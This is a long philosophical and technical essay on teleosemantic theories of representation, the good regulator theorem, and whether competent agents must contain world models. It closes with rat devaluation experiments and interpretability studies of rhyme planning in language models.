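Causation has a direction, but the theory that a state represents whatever causes it can't account for error, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. If someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat, the paper has caused the person's "cat" state. According to the theory, that state then represents cats or crumpled paper, so the person made no mistake. Any other error would likewise add to what the state represents. The theory also gives the wrong answer when nobody is mistaken. If a friend's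 story about a dog reminds a man of his childhood cat, the story has caused his "cat" state, which would then have to represent stories about dogs too.

The rule that a signal represents whatever it correlates with most strongly can't explain why a signal in a frog's brain is about anything beyond the frog's own eye. Suppose 1,000 things move past the frog. A hundred of them are small and dark, and 90 of those are the only edible ones. If the signal fires for exactly the small, dark things, it carries 0.47 bits about whether a thing is small and dark and 0.39 bits about whether it is food. But things outside the frog affect the signal only through the image on the frog's retina, so the signal can never carry more information about them than about that image.

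### Functions and malfunctions

Teleosemantics is the view that what a representation means depends on what natural selection, learning or some similar process shaped it to do. Most versions define a trait's function as the effect that selection favoured it for. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is the heart's function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function. If a brain state has a function in the same sense, it can also fail to perform that function, which allows teleosemantics to explain how a representation can be wrong.

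In *Norms of Intentionality*, Jarvis compares a broken mousetrap with a plastic spoon. Neither catches mice, but only the mousetrap is defective, because the standard of catching mice applies only to it. Meeting this kind of standard isn't necessarily good, since a machine built for torture works correctly when it tortures people.

The philosopher Fred Dretske combined functions with correlation. On his definition, a state indicates a condition if, given the background circumstances, the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. In a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells, a ringing bell indicates a visitor. If people start making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels will ring them too, and ringing will no longer indicate a visitor. Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, so a bell with the function of indicating visitors falsely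 represents a visitor when a squirrel rings it.

He saw a problem with this in certain ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets. The magnets align with the Earth's magnetic field and steer the bacteria down to sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up to oxygen-rich surface water that kills them. If the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, they misrepresent the surface water. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they indicate it correctly. The bacteria's history fits both descriptions, because they reached the sediment by following the field.

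### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers usually discuss this problem using the example of a frog, which flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In a pond these are mostly insects, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander disagree about whether the frog's brain misrepresents the pellet when this happens.

Millikan looks at the system that uses the signal. The frog's prey-catching system spread because it fed frogs, and it fed them only when there was food where they snapped. So the signal means that there is frog food there, and it is false when a pellet triggers it. Neander looks at the system that produces the signal. A frog's visual system doesn't respond to nutrition, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. Selection favoured it for responding to small, dark, moving things, so the signal means that something small, dark and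 moving is there.

The two accounts allow different mistakes. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, sometimes try to catch large objects such as an experimenter's hand.

| What sets off the signal | If it means "frog food" | If it means "small, dark and moving" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A passing fly | Correct | Correct |
| A lead pellet | Mistaken | Correct |
| A hand, in a frog with brain damage | Mistaken | Mistaken |
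| A large, pale, edible grub, in the same frog | Correct | Mistaken |

Jerry Fodor, a critic of teleosemantics, argued that selection can't distinguish between these contents if flies and small, dark, moving things always occurred together. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts always thump when they pump, for example, but they were selected for pumping because only the pumping helped animals survive. This reply is right, but it doesn't settle the frog's case. Responding to small, dark things helped frogs catch them, and catching them fed the frogs, so the prey's appearance and its food value both contributed to the signal's selection. Millikan and Neander each need a further reason to choose one of these causes as what the signal represents.

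Neander also has to explain why the signal isn't about the retinal image. She answers that the visual system responds to the thing in front of the frog by responding to the image, and not the other way round. Millikan can say that images don't feed frogs, but critics reply that a frog can't catch food without an image of it. Millikan's account may also make contents too specific, since eating a fly with a deadly infection wouldn't have helped a frog leave descendants. If the content includes everything that had to go right, the signal might mean "uninfected food, with no crow standing nearby". Millikan excludes constant conditions such as gravity because they don't vary with the signal, but the presence of infections and crows does vary.

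Paul Pietroski invented a species called the kimu to test Millikan's view. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red, such as the sunrise. The climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because of this. On Millikan's account, the state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, even if no living kimu has seen a snorf. Millikan accepts this result, and Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing red.

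But if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will walk straight up to it. Neander's account predicts this behavior, because on her view the state represents red. The content Millikan assigns to the state instead explains why kimu with this habit exist. David Papineau, another defender of teleosemantics, thinks there may be no single right answer for animals that lack separate beliefs and desires. If so, whether the frog's signal is about food or about small, dark things depends on what one wants to explain.

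### Signs with the function of producing something

The frog's signal reports something, whether food or a moving speck, but Millikan's theory also covers goals. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she holds that a directive sign represents what it has the function of bringing about. Signs of that kind persisted because they produced the outcomes that matched them often enough. A new sign has the function of producing the outcome that matches it even if it never does, just as sperm have the function of fertilising an egg although most never do.

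This helps with Scheffler's cat, which crouched at an empty mousehole and gave no sign of whether it wanted a mouse or a bird. If its inner state belongs to a kind that persisted because it led cats to catch mice, then the cat's goal is a mouse, regardless of what the cat would do if one appeared.

Papineau starts his theory from goals. A desire is about the effect that selection favoured it for producing. A belief is about the condition that must hold for actions based on it to satisfy the desires behind them. When a hungry man goes to the fridge, his desire has the function of getting him food. His belief is that there is food in the fridge, because only then will going there satisfy the desire. On this view, there could be no beliefs without desires. A weakness of the theory is that selection may have favoured a desire because of an effect that people don't want. Sexual desire spread partly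 because it led to babies, but many people who feel it don't want babies.

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), Millikan describes signs that report a fact and direct behaviour at the same time. A hen's food call signals to her chicks that there is food and brings them to it. The honeybee's dance shows where nectar is and sends other bees there. Millikan suggests that human intentions may work similarly. If a woman intends to be in Paris on Friday, her intention gets her to the station, and it also represents where she will be, so she knows not to promise to be anywhere else that day.

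The bee's dance both reports that there is nectar in a field and directs other bees to fly there, but the two jobs still differ in direction of fit. If a farmer has mown the field, the report is false, but the bees can still carry out the instruction. Millikan regards signs that only describe or only direct as more demanding, since an animal that has a bare fact must combine it with a separate goal before it can act. The frog's signal is plausibly the simpler kind that does both, meaning roughly "food there" and "snap there" at once.

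### Accuracy with no further use

Abram Demski, a researcher who writes on the theory of agents, keeps the core of teleosemantics but gives biology a smaller role. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, he says that a thing means what some process has optimised it to reflect. This accounts for the difference between the map of New York and the streets, since mapmakers change the map to fit the streets and not the reverse.

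A lie looks like a counterexample, because someone who says "the sun is green today" didn't choose those words to fit the facts. Demski answers that a whole community optimises its language, by discouraging lies and by correcting people who say "wire" when they mean a hose. Several processes can therefore shape one sentence at the same time, so a man can mean a hose when he says "wire" even though the word doesn't mean that.

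When Demski first set out this position, a commenter pointed out that it covered statements and beliefs but not commands, desires or intentions, which have the opposite direction of fit. Demski agreed and said that the analogy with maps had anchored him, and that a full account should cover both directions.

Jarvis's account covers both maps and plans. In his main example, Joe draws a map of Eugene, Oregon, from memory and gets parts of it wrong. José, a city planner, draws a plan for Eugene that leaves most of the city as it is. By coincidence, Joe's errors are exactly the changes José proposes, and the two sheets are identical down to the last molecule. Yet only Joe's sheet is inaccurate. According to Jarvis, this is because the map's purpose is to match the city, while the plan's purpose is for the city to match it. José's sheet would still be a plan even if nobody ever intended to carry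 it out.

Demski regards accuracy as a goal that agents adopt because it helps them achieve so many other goals. But he allows that a process could in principle optimise accuracy without serving any larger goal. He says such a process would still have beliefs, though it would be odd, and one would wonder how it came to exist.

Suppose everyone leaves a harbour town and an automatic tide gauge keeps running with nobody to read it. It predicts each high tide, compares the prediction with the water level and adjusts its settings to reduce the error. By Demski's standard, the gauge has beliefs about the tide. People built it to keep ships off the rocks, which explains how it came to exist, but now it only keeps its predictions accurate.

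So a state can represent something without being of practical use to anyone. This is weaker evidence against the claim that every useful abstraction serves some purpose. If the gauge sorts its records into spring tides and neap tides, the sorting helps with prediction, and a defender of the claim can call prediction the gauge's purpose. But prediction is a purpose in a much weaker sense than winning a war is, because the gauge isn't trying to bring about any particular tide.

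Accuracy alone also can't determine which abstraction to use. A machine that only had to avoid mistakes could print "1 + 1 = 2" forever. The gauge needs a subject, in this case the tide, and a rule for how bad it is to be ten centimetres out. These are the same choices as the relevant variable and the distortion function in lossy compression. The gauge's builders made them, but the gauge can keep using them when they no longer serve anything else.

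### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide by chance and form an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, talks as Davidson would. But Swampman has no ancestors and no past, so if functions depend on history, his heart doesn't have the function of pumping blood and his thoughts aren't about anything. In *Dialogue on What It Means For something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John discuss such a copy that says "this swamp smells terrible", and it is hard to deny that the copy is thinking about the swamp.

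Papineau, Millikan and Neander reply that teleosemantics is a theory about what representation in fact is, like the theory that water is H₂O. Imagining a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up doesn't show that water isn't H₂O. The comparison is less convincing when consciousness is involved. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, and this already looks like a representation.

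Demski's reply separates two meanings of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if some past process optimised it, and structurally optimised if assuming that something optimised it helps to predict what it is like. Swampman's brain is optimised only in the structural sense. The same is true of a cloud of gas whose atoms happen for an instant to spell out "1 + 1 = 2", as some cloud in the universe probably will. Demski treats this as a choice between the structural definition, which gives meaning to both, and the historical definition, which gives it to neither. He adds that even on the historical definition Swampman wouldn't be without thoughts for long, since his brain would start improving them as soon as he looked around.

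A commenter who prefers a structural account argued that Swampman represents things and the gas cloud doesn't, because Swampman has eyes that produce signals and muscles that use them, whereas nothing in the cloud produces or uses the message. This distinguishes the two cases, but it doesn't provide a standard for when Swampman is wrong. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles an exact copy of his old car, except that the needle on the fuel gauge doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed this gauge to do anything, so it is hard to justify calling it broken, though we might want to. Likewise, if Swampman forms with eyes that respond to green as Davidson's do to red, it is unclear what would make his eyes faulty rather than just different from Davidson's.

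In the dialogue, John proposes a structural test that might identify purpose. By this test, a pile of driftwood has the purpose of fitting together if the shortest program that generates it searches for the arrangement that best meets an objective, such as leaving no gaps. Steve objects that a rock can also have a short description without being for anything. John replies that the description has to save bits by including a search for the best option, and that the saving shrinks as the pieces drift apart. The test resembles the comparison of code lengths that Orseau and colleagues used to tell agents from devices, and it applies to Swampman whatever his origin. It could also identify a fault as a departure from an otherwise well-optimised pattern. Steve worries that the result depends on what the observer already knows, since someone who knew the laws of physics and the starting conditions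 could describe any pile without mentioning a purpose.

Nicholas Shea takes a middle position in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). For a system to have a function, he argues, it must produce an outcome robustly, from different starting points and despite disturbances. Something must also have stabilised that behaviour, which could be natural selection, learning, deliberate design, or the fact that the behaviour has helped the system itself to persist. Swampman has no such functions in his first moment, but he begins to acquire them once he has eaten and stayed alive because of it, or burned his hand and learned from it. Shea requires some history because representations are supposed to explain success and failure, and at the first moment Swampman hasn't succeeded or failed at anything. This makes the problem much smaller, but it still implies that Swampman's first impression of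 the swamp wasn't about the swamp.

### Thoughts that selection never favoured

Ordinary people also have thoughts with no history of selection. They can think about unicorns, which never helped anyone survive, about tomorrow, which has never caused a thought about tomorrow, and about quarks, which are everywhere, so nobody gained an advantage from detecting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a desire that probably no one has ever had, to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars while wearing two carrots as horns. If a whole desire gets its content from what earlier desires of the same type achieved, the first person to have this desire would have a desire with no content.

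The usual answer is that people build new thoughts out of old parts. "Carrot", "horn" and "dance" can each have a suitable history even if nobody has combined them before. This also helps explain how Hobbes could have the goal of squaring the circle, because he had the concepts of a circle, a square and equal area, all of which have uses. But it is hard to explain how every complicated concept could come from simpler ones, and philosophers still disagree about whether "democracy" or "quark" could.

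Millikan has another answer, which relies on mechanisms with general functions. An octopus can match a seabed that no octopus has seen before. Selection favoured the mechanism for matching whatever is behind the animal, so each new pattern gets its function from the mechanism and the surroundings together. In the same way, a mechanism for learning faces can acquire the function of recognising a colleague one met yesterday. This works when we can state the general rule that selection favoured. That seems possible for faces, but nobody has stated such a rule for democracy. According to the encyclopedia, rival theories that try to explain meaning in scientific terms don't have a clear answer either.

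### Information that keeps a system going

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) proposes a physical theory in which information is meaningful to a system if the system needs it to keep existing. This definition does not depend on the system's history. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that teleosemantics applies only to things that have undergone natural selection, and that it defines meaning by the past. They also object to theories in which an outside scientist assigns the system a goal.

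They test this by scrambling, which means moving things to different surroundings. Some birds hide food in a forest and remember where. If we moved each bird to a random forest, its memories would be as detailed as before but would no longer match its surroundings, and more birds would starve within the year. If we swapped rocks between fields, they would last just as long. A hurricane needs warm water below it and cool air above, but if we moved it to another place with the same conditions, an hour later it would be much as if we had left it where it was.

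To make this exact, let X be the state of the system and Y the state of its environment. The theory measures how well the system is surviving by a viability function, V, for which Kolchinsky and Wolpert choose the negative of the system's entropy at a later time τ. The reason is that only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so a system that could be in almost any state is probably dead. Full scrambling replaces the starting distribution p(x, y) with p(x)p(y), which removes all correlation between the system and its environment. The value of the information is the viability it preserves:

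ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).

Some of the correlation may make no difference. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also consider partial scrambling, in which a function φ sorts the environment's states into groups and the system keeps only its information about the group. The amount of semantic, or meaningful, information is the smallest amount that preserves the original viability:

S = min I(X; φ(Y)), over all φ with V(φ) = V(actual).

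In their example, an agent stands in the middle of a row of five places, and food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent knows exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. It can eat food in its own place or in the place on either side, so it can reach the three middle places without moving. It only has to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between, which takes 1.37 bits. The other 0.95 bits are meaningless to it. If the agent's information is all scrambled, it often walks the wrong way and dies, and after five steps its viability is 22.1 bits lower.

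The function φ is an abstraction, and survival determines what it keeps, much as a distortion function would. So φ serves a purpose even if the system doesn't represent any goal.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist still chooses the viability function. They reply that, unlike a utility function, it applies to any physical system, and that an agent nearly always has to exist to get what it wants. The scientist's choice of system can also change whether information has a positive or negative value. A honeybee that detects a bear at the hive and stings it usually dies. If the bee's information were scrambled, it would attack when there was nothing to sting, and it would live. The information therefore has a negative value, which in this theory indicates misrepresentation, even though the bee was right about the bear. If the system is the whole colony, the same information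 probably has a positive value.

The theory also has trouble with single mistakes. It defines the content of a state as the probabilities of the environment's conditions given that state, after scrambling has removed whatever doesn't matter. Suppose that when a bird is in a certain memory state, its food is under the oak nine times in ten and under the beech otherwise. The state's content is then "90% oak, 10% beech". When the food is under the beech, the bird digs under the oak and finds nothing, but its state wasn't false, because the content included a 10% chance of the beech. On Millikan's and Neander's theories, an individual signal can be wrong. The theory doesn't explain what a goal is about either, since it measures how a system's state correlates with conditions that already hold.

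### Four purposes for one frog

So far, "purpose" has meant a selected function, a user's aim, accuracy or survival. A pregnancy test used from the 1930s to the 1960s shows how these differ. Doctors injected a woman's urine into a female African clawed frog. If the woman was pregnant, a hormone in the urine usually made the frog lay eggs within a day.

The selected function of the frog's response to hormones is to produce young frogs, which has nothing to do with women. The eggs count as a positive result because the doctor wants to find out whether the patient is pregnant. If a frog lays eggs after being injected with a sample from a woman who isn't pregnant, the test is wrong even if nothing in the frog malfunctioned. A laboratory that injects several frogs with each sample and stops using the unreliable frogs is pursuing accuracy, and it could do this just for practice, with samples from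 nobody in particular. The frogs' survival doesn't depend on that accuracy, since someone could swap all the samples between the frogs and ruin every test without shortening any frog's life.

A user's aim can also differ from a selected function. Jarvis imagines a society that washes with a substance to appease its gods. The practice lasts because the substance kills bacteria, which none of its users has heard of. Killing bacteria is at least one of the things the substance is for, even though its users don't intend it.

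When people say that a useful abstraction must serve a goal, they usually mean a user's goal, such as the general's goal of winning the war. Such a goal explains what the scout's report is for and why the frog's eggs are a test result for the doctor. It can't explain all representation, because the general and the doctor must already represent what they want. Selected functions and survival avoid this problem, because a frog's ancestors could pass on a signal for food without any of them, or natural selection, having a goal in mind.

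## What an agent must represent to pursue goals

Pursuing a goal well seems to require some picture of how the world works. A general who doesn't know where the enemy keeps his bombers will destroy them only by luck. Several researchers have tried to prove a formal version of this claim, and what they can prove depends heavily on how many different goals the agent has to be good at pursuing.

### The good regulator theorem

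A regulator is anything that acts to keep some outcome steady. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to prove that the best and simplest regulator of a system must be a model of it, and inferred that a brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

A gardener controls the temperature of a greenhouse by opening and closing its vents. On sunny days the greenhouse is warm with the vents open and hot with them closed. On cloudy days it is cool with them open and warm with them closed. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome, so the best gardener is the one whose greenhouse varies least in temperature. He keeps the greenhouse always warm by opening the vents when it is sunny and closing them when it is cloudy.

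To prove this, Conant and Ashby suppose that in one kind of weather the gardener sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different temperatures. He could lower the entropy by always choosing the action that leads to the more common of the two temperatures, so he wasn't doing as well as possible. In each kind of weather, then, all the actions of the best gardener must lead to the same temperature. If several actions do, switching among them is needless complexity, and he may as well stick to one. His action is then a function of the weather, r = h(s), which is why they call him a model of the weather.

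This is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. If the greenhouse's walls were thick enough to keep it warm whenever the vents were shut, the best gardener would always keep them shut. "Always shut" is a constant function of the weather, so he would count as a model of the weather even if he never observed it. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, since a greenhouse always at 60°C scores as well as one always at 20°C.

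Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the proof assumes the regulator sees the state of the system directly. The theorem can be extended to a gardener who works from clues, as long as the clues are enough to identify the weather. It then shows that he acts *as if* he had worked out the weather before choosing, but he might just have learned to open the vents whenever the cat is lying on the wall.

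Thobani (2024) similarly objects in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that this theorem and a related one from control theory define "internal model" so loosely that systems without one qualify. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

### Keeping what any goal might need

Wentworth's repair gives the regulator information in two stages. The regulator must decide what to remember from the first stage before it receives the second, which can change what it ought to do. He calls the problems the regulator might face later "games".

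The scout has to record more if the general waits to choose a goal. The airfield might be empty or have fighters, bombers or both. If the scout knows that the general will ask about bombers, he can write down "bombers" or "no bombers", which takes 0.81 bits on average. But if the general will choose tomorrow between a raid on the bombers and an ambush for the fighters, the scout has to record which of the four possibilities is true, which takes the full 1.75 bits.

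If fog left the scout unsure what he saw, he has to record probabilities. Suppose a raid is worth ordering only if the chance of bombers is above 50%. Then the scout need not record whether he thinks the chance is 60% or 70%, because the general would attack either way. He does need to if the general might also consider a different raid that is worthwhile only above 65%. Wentworth calls a set of games sufficiently rich if, for any two different states of belief about the system, at least one game has a different best strategy under each. With such a set, the smallest adequate note encodes the scout's probabilities for the possible states of the airfield and nothing else.

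This is a model in a more serious sense than the gardener's habit, but it requires demanding conditions. The agent has to make the best possible decisions and keep only the information it needs to do so. The information must arrive in at least two parts, and the later part must be able to present the agent with enough different problems. Someone also has to specify what the system is. The bluejays still don't appear in the note unless some order the general might give would depend on them.

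### Agents that are good at many goals

Wentworth's agent has to be perfect, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about agents that may fail fairly often, as long as they are competent at a wide range of goals. The agent's world has finitely many states, at least two actions, and rules that don't change. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then the cellar", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

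The idea of the proof is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a hotel porter can free a jammed lift door with a shove, and that a shove works three times in ten. We give him a goal he can meet in two ways. He can ring a bell and then have at most k of his next ten shoves work, or he can knock and then have more than k work. With k = 2, he has a 38% chance of success if he rings and a 62% chance if he knocks, so a competent porter knocks. With k = 3, ringing gives him a 65% chance, so he rings. We can infer from where he switches, using only his choices, that the chance of a shove working is about 0.3.

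By repeating this for every state and action, an outsider can build a model of the world from the agent's choices alone. If P is the true probability that a given action leads from one given state to another, and P̂ is the outsider's estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of 100 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,000 steps. But for a rare accident with P = 0.001, the limit for 100 steps is about 0.005, so the agent could be wrong about the accident's frequency by a factor of about five.

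Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The guarantee does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind can make choices that don't narrow down what any single transition probability could be. A walker choosing between two bridges needs to know only which is more likely to hold, and the right choice is the same whether their chances of holding are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%.

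In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an agent with a single long-term goal. An observer who initially knows nothing about the world's transition probabilities is told the best action in each state. With N states and m actions, the observer gains exactly N log₂ m bits about the world, because there are mᴺ possible policies and each is best in an equal share of possible worlds. This holds for any reward that is not the same in every state.

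In a world with 20 states and five actions, an agent's policy supplies about 46 bits of information about the world. A full description of that world has 1,900 numbers that can vary freely, so the policy supplies about a fortieth of a bit for each. An agent with one goal needs some information about the world, but far less than a complete model.

Later papers cover the cases between one goal and all goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that any imperfect agent of a common type will do arbitrarily badly, relative to the best agent, at some sufficiently long goal. For example, an agent that is 99% as likely as the best agent to succeed at each stage of a task is less than 1% as likely to complete 500 stages in a row. They therefore check an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition. Their algorithm takes that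 transition's true probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent's choices match a known world but can't discover an unknown one.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes only that agents perform well on average, and allows them to act partly at random or without seeing everything. He finds that what an agent has to represent depends on which distinctions its tasks test, and notes that no theorem could show that it must draw a distinction no task tests. He also shows that if two agents have no superfluous memory and do almost perfectly on the same tasks, they must draw the same distinctions relevant to their decisions. This result resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis but is weaker, since it holds the tasks fixed. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) likewise derives a partial world model from competence at bringing about a limited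 set of intended effects.

These results are about information, and Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. Someone who questions the porter for long enough can work out how often a shove succeeds, but it doesn't follow that anything in the porter's head stands for that number, let alone has the function of doing so.

### Conic sections before Kepler

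A plane that cuts through a cone at a shallow angle makes an ellipse. A plane parallel to the cone's side makes a parabola, and a steeper one makes a hyperbola. Apollonius of Perga wrote the most important ancient work on these curves, the *Conics*, around 200 BC. According to Winter's biographical article on Apollonius, the curves began as a mental exercise, pushing a plane through a cone, and Johannes Kepler was among the later readers of the *Conics*. In 1609 Kepler published his finding that Mars moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus.

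Apollonius of Perga already saw a use for conic sections in geometry, though people often cite them as an abstraction that had no purpose for eighteen centuries. *Apollonius of Perga on beautiful theorems* (2026) quotes his preface, which recommends the theorems of his third book both for their beauty and for their use in solving other geometrical problems. He certainly didn't have the orbit of Mars in mind. He did work on the planets, and Ptolemy credits him with proofs about the points where a planet seems to stop and turn back, but he used combinations of circles for that work. As far as we know, he never applied conic sections to the motion of the planets.

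Wentworth's repaired theorem helps explain why the *Conics* was worth copying out in the meantime. An agent that doesn't yet know its task benefits from keeping information that could help with many possible tasks. Information about ellipses is a good candidate because ellipses appear in many settings. For example, the shadow of a round plate on a table is an ellipse, and a pencil traces an ellipse when it pulls a loop of string taut around two pins. Five numbers specify the size, shape, position and tilt of any ellipse on a sheet of paper, so they can replace a long list of points wherever the curve applies.

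The theorem doesn't fully cover this case, however. The scout knows which orders the general might give, but no Greek geometer could have listed "find the orbit of Mars" as a possible task. Hindsight also makes the bet look safer than it was. Nicomedes, who lived at about the same time as Apollonius, invented a curve called the conchoid and used it to trisect angles, but it has found no comparable use in astronomy.

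*No Abstraction Without a Goal* holds that information is useful only if some goal is being pursued. One objection is that the scout writes his note before the general has chosen a goal for it to serve. A defender can answer that the scout already has a goal, which is to be ready for whatever the general decides. That is fair, and it saves the claim that every useful abstraction serves some purpose.

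But a goal of this kind explains very little about which abstraction the scout chooses. If the set of possible orders is rich enough, the best note consists of his probabilities for the airfield, and adding more orders doesn't change it. Two generals who hadn't settled on a plan when the scout wrote his note would want the same note, even if they later chose opposite plans. The purpose explains why the scout keeps a record, but what the record must contain depends on the airfield, what he could see of it, and the decision to watch it rather than the birds.

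Kepler's purpose is no help in explaining why Apollonius studied the ellipse. It explains why we still talk about him.

### Tables, thermostats and planners

The theorems about how much an agent must know about the world don't settle whether it must also represent its goal. The agents that Richens and colleagues study receive each goal as an input, so the theorem assumes that the goal is stated somewhere. In the model used by Harwood and colleagues, the agent has one fixed reward and needs only a list of one action for each state, which doesn't include the reward.

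| System | What it stores | What has to change if the goal changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table | An action for each situation | Possibly every entry |
| Thermostat | A target, and a rule for correcting errors | The target |
| Planner | A target, and a model of what its actions do | The target |

A lookup table can pursue a goal perfectly without representing it. The goal explains why the designer filled in the table as she did, but changing the goal requires writing a new table. A thermostat only needs someone to turn the dial. A planner can also be given a new goal without being rebuilt, and unlike a thermostat, it can reach targets that require a long series of different actions, because it can work out what each action would lead to.

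This suggests why agents with many goals would tend to store goals separately. Suppose a world has 20 states, and an agent can be asked to reach any state in a chosen set. There are about a million such sets, so a table with one entry per state for each set would have about 21 million entries. A planner needs only the 1,900 numbers that describe the world, plus 20 bits to specify the set. Storing goals separately therefore saves memory, but this doesn't prove that agents must do it, and an agent with plenty of memory and few goals doesn't have this reason to.

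It can be hard to tell from outside whether a system has foresight. Conant and Ashby describe how a cow keeps its blood at a steady temperature. One centre in the brain produces more heat when the blood cools. Like a thermostat, it can never keep the temperature perfectly steady, because the blood has to cool before it responds. But if someone blows icy air at the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. A table with the entry "cold skin, make heat" would produce this response, even though it looks like foresight.

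In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth recalls that biologists describe even the bacterium *E. coli* as keeping an internal model of its world and using it to make decisions, but that the models of it that they write down are simple dynamical systems.

### Changing the outcome to find the goal

Experimenters can separate these cases by changing the outcome and seeing whether the behaviour changes before the agent can learn anything new about the behaviour itself. In a 1981 study, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. Then, away from the lever, they made some rats ill after eating the pellets they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free ones. Finally, they put the rats back with the lever, which no longer delivered anything.

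The rats that had come to dislike the earned pellets pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free ones. A general loss of appetite can't explain the difference, because all the rats had come to dislike one of the two foods. Nor can a stored rule such as "lever, press", because no rat had been poisoned after pressing the lever, so nothing had weakened the rule. The rats must have combined their knowledge that pressing brings this pellet with what they had since learned about the pellet.

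The following year, Adams reported that the effect depends on practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once the pellets made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 went on pressing. The second group seems to have acquired a habit, which the situation triggers whether or not the animal wants the result. Both groups may have moved their paws in the same way, but only the first group's pressing depended on a represented outcome.

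Researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect of practice in people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create habits through extra training. In a preregistered study run jointly by four laboratories and published in 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues found no overall effect of the amount of training. These results make it uncertain how quickly people form habits in a laboratory, but they don't undermine the inference from the rats that did stop pressing.

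Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI systems, can change a represented outcome directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Internal features associated with "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line, even though a language model produces text a word or part of a word at a time and could have reached the end of the line before looking for a rhyme.

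When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green", even though that didn't rhyme. So the state affected the words before the last one, as a plan should. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70% of the time. But the researchers found such states in only about half of the poems they examined.

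Later studies disagree about how common this is:

- Nainani and colleagues, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), found that a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, completed the same sort of poem by improvising.
- Maar and colleagues, in *What's the Plan?* (2026), could change the rhymes of many models, and the words leading up to them, by altering their internal states at the end of the first line. They conclude that planning occurs even in models with about a billion parameters.
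- Hanna and Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, report that models in the Qwen-3 family often identify a rhyme in advance, but that even the larger ones seldom plan far ahead for it.

These studies use different tests, so their disagreement may be more about what counts as planning than about the models. The evidence that many models have early information about the rhyme is stronger than the evidence that they regularly build the whole line around it.

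The experiments also leave open whether the "rabbit" state is a goal or a forecast. The model writes the line it would be forecasting, so either kind of state could have the effects that Lindsey and colleagues found. A better test would force an awkward word into the middle of the line. If the model then worked its way back to "rabbit", the state would be acting like a goal, and if it switched to whatever rhyme had become likely, the state would be acting more like a forecast. The rats are easier to classify, because a rat that merely expected a pellet would have no reason to press the lever less after coming to dislike pellets.

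### Goals in the agent's own terms

An agent that represents a goal has to represent it in some terms, and this has a strange consequence. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues to agents that can't see everything. Even in a world where every state looks exactly the same, an outsider can recover the transition probabilities from a sufficiently good agent.

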